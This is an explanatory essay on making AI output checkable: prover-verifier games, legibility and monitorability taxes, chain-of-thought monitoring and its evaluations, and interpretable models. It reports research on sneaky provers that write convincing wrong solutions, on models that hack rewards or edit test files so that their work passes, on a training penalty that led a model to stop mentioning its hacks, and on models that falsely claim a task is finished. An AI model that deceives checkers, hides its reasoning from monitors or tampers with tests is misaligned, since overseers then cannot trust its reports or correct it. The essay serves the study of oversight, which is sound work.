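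Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the most worrying of the four, because people then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and all of it looked legitimate to them.

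## Training models to give answers that can be checked

A language model's mistakes are not visibly marked, unlike the wrong paths in the maze experiments. Developers can try to train a model so that its correct solutions are easy to confirm and its wrong ones are hard to pass off as correct. One method is a game between two AI models in which a prover argues for an answer and a verifier decides whether to accept it.

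### The prover-verifier game

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set up the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover is powerful but untrustworthy, because training rewards it whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the right answer is no. The verifier is weaker, and training rewards it for answering correctly, so it can use the prover's messages only as far as it can confirm them.

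One of their tests used 10-by-10 grids of red and blue squares. Each grid had a small plus sign hidden in it, and the task was to decide whether the plus was a particular colour. The verifier could see only part of the grid and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus when the answer was yes. When the answer was no, it sent the position of the most misleading patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

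A verifier might score well in training without checking anything, for example by relying on a quirk in the prover's messages that reveals the answer. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and had a program search for messages that would make it wrongly output yes. The search almost always failed, but it succeeded every time against a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover.

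The outcome also depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, because any information would help the verifier answer no when that is correct. If the verifier commits first, before it knows the question, its best choice is a rule that accepts only genuine evidence, since the prover will exploit any gap. The result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its strategy knowing that the follower will respond as well as it can.

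### What the equilibrium theorem shows

Kirchner and colleagues, working at OpenAI, extended the game to word problems from grade-school mathematics. The prover now writes a whole solution, z, to a problem x, and the verifier gives it a score v(x, z) from 0 to 1. In its helpful role the prover should write correct solutions. In its sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that look right. The two parts of checkability become

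completeness: for every x, the helpful solution h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: for every prover s of the same kind and every x, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

This version of completeness is stricter than the usual one, because the prover must also get every problem right.

The verifier loses points for misjudging a solution from either role. The prover always earns more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it earns more for higher-scoring ones. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier goes first, a verifier and a helpful prover are in equilibrium exactly when they are complete and sound.

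In equilibrium, the verifier accepts no wrong solutions and the helpful prover gets every problem right. If the verifier accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by writing it, and the verifier would lose points that a better rule would have saved. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it would get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution, whatever score the verifier gave that solution.

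The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, so it always finds the solution with the highest reward. It also assumes that at least one of the possible verifiers never errs, which may not be true when the verifier is a small model. Nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove that the similar theorem by Anil and colleagues fails without some of its restrictions on the players. These theorems give a reason to try the game, but only experiments can show whether the trained models' answers can be checked.

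### One round of training

Each round has two phases and starts with both models reset to their original versions. The researchers split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never train on the same ones.

In the first phase, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with an answer key.

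In the second phase, the verifier stays fixed and the prover is trained by reinforcement learning. A single model plays both prover roles, with the role specified in its prompt. The model writes a batch of solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each score. If a solution scores above average, its reward is this difference when the solution fits the role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. Every other solution gets a reward of −1.

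Suppose four solutions in the helpful role have adjusted scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The first earns 2 if it is correct, and the second earns −1 if it is incorrect. The last two earn −1 each, correct or not.

This breaks the theorem's conditions, since a correct but unconvincing solution can earn no more than a wrong one. But a reward that met the conditions worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles under that reward, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the mistake.

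The round ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful role's correct ones. Those wrong solutions are added to the verifier's training examples for the next round, so the same trick no longer works and the prover must find another.

### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover by rewarding only correct final answers. The prover's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often worked through the same problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training.

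They then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different models, with at most 45 seconds for each, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Half the solutions were wrong, so nobody could do well by accepting everything. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people took longer to judge the outcome-only model's solutions than the original model's and made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where checking matters most.

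Checkability training avoided this decline. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the original model's. But checkability training raised the prover's accuracy only about half as much as outcome-only training did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% with checkability training and 80% with outcome-only training. This gap is the legibility tax, and the 2024 study was the first to measure it this way.

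It isn't clear that the gain in legibility was worth the lost accuracy. Out of 100 problems, the legible model gets 40 wrong and the outcome-only model 20. If people misjudge 15% of the legible model's solutions and 30% of the other's, and are equally likely to misjudge right and wrong ones, they accept six wrong answers from each model. They also reject 43 of the legible model's answers and 38 of the other's, so the legible model leaves them slightly more work to redo. At these accuracies, the legible model leaves fewer errors only if people accept more than twice as large a share of the outcome-only model's wrong answers.

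Legible solutions had the advantage of being quicker to judge. The comparison with outcome-only training also depends on when that training stopped. Kirchner and colleagues note that stopping it earlier would have produced a less accurate but more legible model, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

The contractors judged solutions that the helpful prover had got wrong by accident. Soundness also requires the checker to reject solutions written to deceive. The sneaky prover's late solutions could be subtle. In one, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution sets out every step properly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

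The AI verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them, and the attacks took longer to succeed with each round. No attack after the first round succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed when the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was pretrained with a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round.

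The evidence on human checkers is poor and comes from a pilot in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the fall. Practice may also have affected the results, but it would probably have raised accuracy, in which case the pilot understates how deceptive the solutions became. The researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed, though the paper's abstract reports the fall without this warning. If the fall is real, checkability training made the helpful role's solutions easier for people to check but also made the sneaky role better at fooling them.

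In Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments, GPT-4o argued over whether a program met its specification, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged. The best versions of the game made the judge about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. A later change to the training method also made the judge trained alone much more accurate, so part of that gain probably came from a weak baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day raise the same concern about their own work, warning that these games train a strong model to mislead a weaker one at least some of the time, and that the skill could carry over to manipulating people.

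The size of the verifier also affects the result. In the OpenAI study, training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution to a question about a father's age ended with a total of 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier stopped getting more robust.

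Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small model can't verify the solutions, while a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, and their human data for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot. But if their explanation is right, a developer can't simply use the best available model as the checker.

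### Separating solving from explaining

If the legible solutions had kept the 80% accuracy, only three wrong answers in the example above would have gone undetected instead of six. To achieve this, Kirchner and colleagues proposed letting one model solve the problem by any method and having another turn its working into a clear justification. They thought their figures might overstate the legibility tax because they had used the same text both to solve the problem and to justify the answer.

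Kim and Lee trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. A sneaky translator wrote persuasive solutions with wrong answers, and was given the correct answer so that it could avoid it. Completeness here requires only that the verifier accept correct answers, so the system can be checkable without always being right. Kim and Lee also prove an equilibrium theorem much like the earlier one.

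They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain (their version of the older method) | 22.3% |

The translator's accuracy is weak evidence that the tax has vanished, because its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator copied that answer 99.8% of the time. Whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check matters more, and Kim and Lee did not have people judge that.

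The 22.3% may also be a poor guide to the older method. Kim and Lee changed several details of the training, including the learning algorithm and the verifier's objective. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current models. They also point out that their single model could not reason before writing its proof, and that this may be another main cause of the tax. If so, one model that does rough work first might do as well as two, because the benefit would come from keeping the rough work separate from the finished solution.

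One sample problem also raises doubt about whether checkability training makes solutions easier to check. It asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before the training, the translator wrote a wordy solution that ended by adding 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, it listed 42 and 126 and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator listed the same two numbers and gave the answer as 126. These last two solutions differ only in the final line, so the reader has to do the missing sum to tell which is right.

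Kim and Lee present the shorter version as an improvement, and it may be one for such an easy sum. On harder problems, a shorter version could leave out the step the reader most needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip something that only a strong model could fill in.

Another way to keep solutions readable is to reward a model for writing as people do. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a reward for correct results with one for matching human examples. It reports that accuracy improved as much as with the correctness reward alone, and that the model exploited flaws in the reward less. This might prevent the drift into unintelligible text that Kirchner and colleagues saw. But a solution in a familiar style isn't necessarily easier to check, as the sneaky prover's paint calculation shows.

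### What a rewritten solution leaves out

A rewritten solution can prove that an answer is right without showing how the model found it. The solver might have guessed, tried a dozen methods or reproduced the answer from its training data, and the translator would still produce a tidy derivation. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether to accept the answer, as Fok argued about explanations in general.

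The translator's omissions matter more when the answer is wrong. The solver's rough work might contain a guess or an abandoned check that would warn a reader, and a translator that aims for clarity is likely to remove it. In Kim and Lee's theory, the translator even gets a higher reward for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, and only a sound verifier prevents it from succeeding. The reward they use in practice gives no credit for this. But the translator's prompt doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, and 43% of this solver's answers are.

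Mathematicians face a similar problem with AI-written proofs. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, notes that in a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies. Too much polish removes these signs and makes the text "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao also complains that AI tools reveal little about how they solved a problem, so readers miss the false starts that would help them absorb the result. Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show readers where the difficulty lay or which approaches failed.

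An overseer looking for misconduct also needs the solver's original reasoning, which can stay available even when solving and rewriting are separated. Kirchner and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the solver's chain of thought free of pressure to look good, because such pressure might teach a model to conceal its intentions. This helps the overseer only if they can access and read the chain of thought as well as the rewritten solution.

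### Training without an answer key

Both methods need problems with known answers, because training requires labeling each solution as right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on such problems would still write legible solutions to other problems, but they used only one set of problems and didn't test this.

Mathematical proofs often have no final answer to compare with a known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to predict the scores and list each proof's faults. The verifier could get full marks by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the reasons, so the researchers trained another model to check that the faults were real. They rewarded the model that wrote the proofs for good proofs and for assessing its own work honestly. In the last two rounds, repeated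 checks by the AI verifiers entirely replaced the experts' scoring.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, with human experts marking its proofs. The best human score was 90. Accuracy and checkability rose together here, which is not very surprising, because a proof with a gap in it counts as a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues started the prover from the verifier's weights, so the two models were the same size. Their results show that a strong checker can help a model write rigorous proofs, but not that a much weaker checker, or a person in a hurry, could follow them.

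Instead of training the verifier, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, train models to prove each answer to a fixed verification algorithm. If that algorithm is sound, no model can make it accept a wrong answer, however the model was trained. Training models to produce proofs need not reduce their accuracy. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), training a small model with rewards from formal verification produced the best accuracy and the most verifiable reasoning of the methods compared. But someone must first write an algorithm that can recognize a valid proof, and nobody has one for most of the work people give to language models.

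In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask what an ordinary person could achieve by checking only parts of an argument. Suppose an AI claims that two large tables of numbers multiply to give a third. The person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes much less work than the full multiplication and exposes a wrong result at least half the time. After five checks, a wrong result has at most about a 3% chance of going undetected. The AI's skill at persuasion makes no difference, because the person picks each list at random after the AI has committed to its answer.

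These figures assume the person makes no mistakes. Someone who does each check correctly 98% of the time would get all five right only 90% of the time, so extra checks protect against false claims but also make it more likely that a true one fails. Most arguments are also harder to check by sampling than a multiplication is. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random finds the problem 1% of the time, and the organizer would do better to check all 100.

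## Reading a model's reasoning, and what that costs

A program can pass all its tests because the model that wrote it also tampered with the tests. An overseer who checks only the test results will miss this. The evidence is in the model's actions and its chain of thought, and it is often easier to find in the chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, to monitor an advanced reasoning model during its training. GPT-4o checked the model's work on coding tasks for reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task as intended. It did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

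### Why the reasoning is informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to contain useful evidence. A model needs to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones anyway.

Models need to write out long reasoning because of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token (a word or part of a word) up through a fixed stack of layers, and nothing flows back down. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as text and then reads it. If a model has 60 layers and each does one step of work, any chain of more than 60 dependent steps has to pass through the text. The model then uses its chain of thought as working memory, and people can usually follow that text because the model learned to write from human language.

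Models also tend to write down more reasoning than necessary, but this is less dependable because nothing requires them to. So the argument for reading a model's reasoning is strongest for misconduct that takes a lot of thought, such as planning undetected sabotage, and weakest for a simple lie. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more of it internally.

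Even on a hard task, a model may leave the incriminating part of its reasoning unwritten. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in cases where the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. For instance, a model might have to write out a long calculation and still not mention a hint that swayed its conclusion. These failures don't result from an unreasonable standard, because the paper tests only whether a monitor can tell that something was among the key factors behind the answer, not whether the text records every detail.

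### How it could become unreadable

Outcome-only training can make a model's language drift. The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with a mild form of this when it trained its R1 reasoning model by adding a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly reduced performance. That reduction is a legibility tax, though far smaller than the one in the previous section.

Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct pressures. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that look good may also make its reasoning look good. If developers read the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the remaining flaws may be the ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

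A new architecture could remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. The more steps a model can take internally, the weaker the argument from working memory becomes.

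Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning to a degree that their developers may not have measured. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

The monitor is often a cheaper and weaker model, so the reasoning has to be clear enough for such a model to use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested this with 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, on problems in maths, science and logic. The researchers cut each piece off at various points and had two small models finish the problem from there. They scored each of the 12 models by how often the small models got the right answer, averaged over the cut-off points. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate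 of the 12, with 81% of its answers right, but its reasoning ranked 11th on this score.

The paper's reported correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness is weak evidence of a trade-off. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third on accuracy, came first and third on usefulness. The correlation between the two rankings of the 12 models is about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Short reasoning wasn't reliably better or worse. The study also used only problems that all the strong models had solved, but an overseer most needs to follow reasoning that has gone wrong.

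### When a penalty hides the problem

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence if they penalize what it contains. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google, not used for any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the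 decline.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks the model didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46, about four times as many, while those it admitted to would fall only from 89 to 80. The model still disclosed most of its hacks, though probably in fewer or milder words. Anyone who tracked only its vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

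Rewards and penalties on the reasoning don't always do this. The effect depends on whether the highest-scoring reasoning can still describe what the model has to do to get a good score for its answer. In Google's run it couldn't, because hacking raised the score for the answer, while describing the hacking honestly lowered the score for the reasoning. Training then favours a model that hacks without disclosing it.

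Requiring the model to reason in capital letters would create no such conflict, because the model could still admit to a hack in capitals. DeepSeek's language reward looks harmless for the same reason. A reward for sound reasoning steps could help, since a model that writes better steps is also more likely to reach the right answer. A length limit does little harm if it leaves room for all the necessary steps, but it conflicts with the task if it doesn't.

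Experiments on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and planting a backdoor in code, support this account. Monitorability collapsed when the two rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. Conflicting rewards also took much more pressure to have an effect, which may explain why the reasoning stayed readable in some earlier studies that penalized it. But the account assumes that the reasoning is open to begin with and that the model needs it to solve the task, so it doesn't cover a simple lie that the model could tell without writing out any reasoning.

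Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues think supervising the reasoning might make some models much better behaved, and that a developer could justify a small loss of monitorability in return. The developer would have to know how large the loss was to make that judgment.

### Three kinds of test

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025; ICML 2026) presents 13 evaluations for measuring monitorability, usually with another model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the monitor. It does not address whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects its inner workings.

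In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt and see whether the model's answers change. The monitor then decides whether the change influenced the model. The simplest version adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. More natural versions add a patient's own guess to medical notes, or present the user as a party to the dispute the model is judging.

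A process test uses problems that have only a few ways to reach the right answer. One example asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travels before it decays. Experts listed three valid solutions, all based on relativity. A model that gets the answer right has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.

An outcome-property test uses behaviour that researchers can establish from the result. For example, they give the model a coding task with requirements that no program could legitimately meet. If the model's program passes its tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect it.

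### Scoring the monitor

The basic score is

monitorability = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases cleared.

A real case is one with the property in question, such as cheating. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would mislead because it depends on how often the model misbehaves. If a model cheats in 1% of cases, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores 0 under Guan and colleagues' formula.

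This makes the score suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, but an overseer can't predict the number of false alarms from it alone. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of real cases and clears 95% of the others, for a score of 0.855. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, then in a million tasks the monitor catches 90 of 100 real cases and raises about 50,000 false alarms. A monitor that flags 86% and clears 99.5% has almost the same score but raises only about 5,000. Guan and colleagues didn't adjust their monitors to limit false alarms on everyday traffic, though they say false alarms haven't been a big obstacle when they use similar monitors inside OpenAI.

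Intervention tests need a further adjustment, because a model may pick the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers gets the full score for this part of the test.

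That is a lenient standard. In the example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint accounts for 80 of the 85 points. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get a perfect score. The process tests are lenient in another way, because they measure only the share of valid routes that the monitor finds. They have no clear negative cases, since a wrong answer may come from an arithmetic error rather than an invalid route.

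Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored much higher than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning. The monitors' weaknesses fit the argument about working memory fairly well. In one set of tasks with broken tools, some models falsely reported that they had finished, and the monitor missed some of these lies, which take almost no reasoning to tell. Monitorability was also very low when models shifted their moral judgments to please the user.

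Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's own models and three from other developers that make their full reasoning available. They left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because outsiders could see only summaries. Customers who see only a summary can't do this kind of monitoring themselves. But Korbak and colleagues warn that if companies publish the full reasoning, they might then train it to look respectable. They don't recommend for or against publishing it.

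### What ordinary training does

Guan and colleagues also measured monitorability during two large reinforcement-learning runs, which produced early versions of the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex run. These changes mostly tracked the length of the reasoning. The researchers conclude that training at this scale doesn't meaningfully reduce monitorability, but they stress that two runs are limited evidence.

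The researchers were less successful at detecting narrow damage. When they rewarded a model for obscuring its reasoning in general, its scores fell sharply. When they penalized only the mention of three specific topics, scores declined on just one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect that the topics seldom came up in training, so the model may have learned little from the penalty. The result could also mean that a developer who accidentally penalizes one kind of admission won't notice unless an evaluation happens to cover it.

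The early rise doesn't always occur. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models on different mixtures of maths, coding, science and instruction-following tasks. Instruction-following tasks reward a model for meeting explicit requirements for its response. The rewards covered only the correctness and format of the answers. The table shows each model's highest average monitorability, measured with the same basic score that Guan and colleagues used.

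| Training tasks | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Everything except instruction-following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Everything together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Everything else first, then instruction-following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following tasks to the training mixture made both models more monitorable. Training on science alone made Qwen3-4B much less monitorable on coding questions, and slightly less so even on science. Gains in capability correlated positively with monitorability on some subjects and negatively on others, and the pattern differed between the models.

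The models in the last row of the table have an unfair advantage because they trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800. Xiong and colleagues also report that most of the gain came in the first 300 steps. They measured that gain from the starting score to the highest score in the period, so random fluctuation alone would have produced some gain. They measured later gains from that peak, so the slowdown may look sharper than it was.

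More seriously, the gains came with more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, but the answers didn't depend more strongly on the reasoning. Most of the tests hide a hint in the prompt and check the text for signs of it. A model that has learned to work through everything in its prompt will mention the hint more often and score higher, but it may be no more open about motives that don't appear in the prompt.

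### The monitorability tax

Longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so a developer can improve monitorability by using more computing power. The simplest way is to let the same model think for longer. Guan and colleagues found that using a smaller model and letting it think for even longer could be better.

For OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing power for the largest model's initial training as for the smallest's. They then gave all the models the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models that did equally well on standard tests. A smaller model thinking for longer was often about as capable as a larger one thinking briefly, and easier to monitor. This is probably because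 a larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so more of its thinking can stay out of the text.

OpenAI presents the result as a graph. The table uses invented figures to show how the comparison works. The smaller model is a quarter the size of the larger one, so each token takes about a quarter as much compute, but it writes ten times as many tokens.

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning | Large model, longer reasoning |
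|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Monitorability | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Computing cost per task | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A developer who switches from the first option to the second keeps the same share of correct answers and pays 2.5 times as much for computing. This extra cost is the monitorability tax. In the prover-verifier experiments, by contrast, making solutions legible led to fewer correct answers.

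The two taxes are less separate for a developer on a fixed budget. A developer already willing to use 2.5 units per task could choose the third option and get 64% of answers right, so choosing the more monitorable model means giving up four percentage points of accuracy. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the small loss of capability.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how often the model misbehaves and how much harm it does. Suppose that the switch costs an extra k per task and raises the share of misconduct that the monitor catches by d. If the model misbehaves in a share p of tasks and each case that slips through costs L, the switch pays when

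k < p × d × L.

If k is 10 cents, d is 0.25 and p is one in 10,000, L must be more than $4,000. If misconduct is a hundred times rarer, that threshold rises to $400,000. The tax is therefore easy to justify for an agent that can move money or change important software, but hard for a chatbot that suggests recipes. The formula assumes that an overseer can stop the harm once the monitor raises an alarm, that false alarms don't become more common, and that both models misbehave equally often. The last assumption is doubtful, because a smaller model may have different faults.

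The experiment has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could rule out long reasoning in a live conversation.

Asking a model follow-up questions about its answer may be a cheaper way to get more evidence. Guan and colleagues asked, for example, whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The replies helped less than the reasoning behind them. A developer could keep the large model and ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases, but that wouldn't help with misconduct that nobody had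 reason to suspect.

### How far to trust the tests

OpenAI released some of these evaluations for other developers to use. In August 2026, researchers who had tried them published a critique in which they questioned how well the evaluations measure monitorability but called the work a valuable contribution.

Their first complaint is that the hint tests leave out most problems, because a problem counts only if the hint clearly changes the model's answers. The critics ran models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on three sets of problems. On average, 16% to 24% of the problems counted in two of the sets, and 3% to 5% in the third. The problems that counted also differed between models, so two models' scores could be based on largely different problems.

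This matters for the monitorability tax, which is based on comparing models of different sizes. If a hint sways a small model on easy problems and a large one only on hard problems, a gap in their scores may partly reflect the difference in questions. Guan and colleagues drop a whole evaluation from a comparison when one of the models shows too little of the behaviour, but the remaining questions can still differ between models.

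The critics also found that some of the "impossible" coding tasks were possible. OpenAI's researchers had made each task by taking a known solution and requiring one that was far shorter or faster. In one task, the known solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program of 93 characters. That program is scored as cheating, so a monitor that correctly doesn't flag it loses marks.

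Stricter limits caused a different problem. When a task called for a program of at most 20 characters, the model treated the limit as a mistake, changed it in the test file and wrote a sensible program. The critics lean towards calling this cheating, but not with certainty. On the tasks with length limits, monitorability rose by about 17 percentage points when they counted only hacks with no good excuse. So this flaw makes models look less monitorable than they are, and it is likely to get worse as models become better at finding honest solutions.

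The critics' broadest objection is that only the outcome-property tests deal directly with catching misconduct. An intervention test measures how well a model reports what influenced it, and a process test measures how fully it writes out its steps. Guan and colleagues see a use for neutral tests of this kind because a monitor has little misconduct to find in well-behaved models. They report some correlation between the neutral tests and the others on current models. But according to OpenAI's summary of the work, how well the neutral tests predict real failures is an open question.

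*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran into this problem when it applied the released tests to DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma model with a different architecture. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma, even though its reasoning was shorter, which is mildly reassuring about one new architecture. But DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the only outcome-property test available to the researchers, so that test could not show whether a monitor would catch it if it did.

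OpenAI has marked two of its evaluations as deprecated and says it is working to fix them. Better labels would correct the tasks that were wrongly classed as impossible, but the shortage of realistic examples of misconduct is harder to fix. The critics suggest a shared collection of incidents from actual use that includes the model's reasoning, but they doubt that companies will want to publish theirs.

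## Where checkability costs little or no accuracy

Neither the legibility tax nor the monitorability tax is universal. For some tasks, a model simple enough to read in full is about as accurate as any other.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument is mainly about structured data, which here means tables whose columns are naturally meaningful, such as age or number of previous arrests. Rudin argues that short lists of rules often predict about as well as neural networks on such data.

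COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its false positive and false negative rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

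Clerical mistakes are less likely with the short model. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has at least one mistake 73% of the time, and a form with three entries only 3% of the time. A judge can also easily see that the three rules don't account for how serious the current charge is. COMPAS doesn't account for it either, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

The comparison is weak evidence about complexity, though. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the owner published it. The example therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Readable models let the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions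 about its origin, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were simple.

Rudin's own method still puts a price on simplicity. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. If the best ten-rule list were wrong in 30% of cases and the best three-rule list in 35%, CORELS would choose the three rules (0.38 against 0.40) and lose five percentage points of accuracy. Rudin claims that on structured data there is often no such gap. Rudin also suggests requiring organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are, so that buyers can see whether there is a gap.

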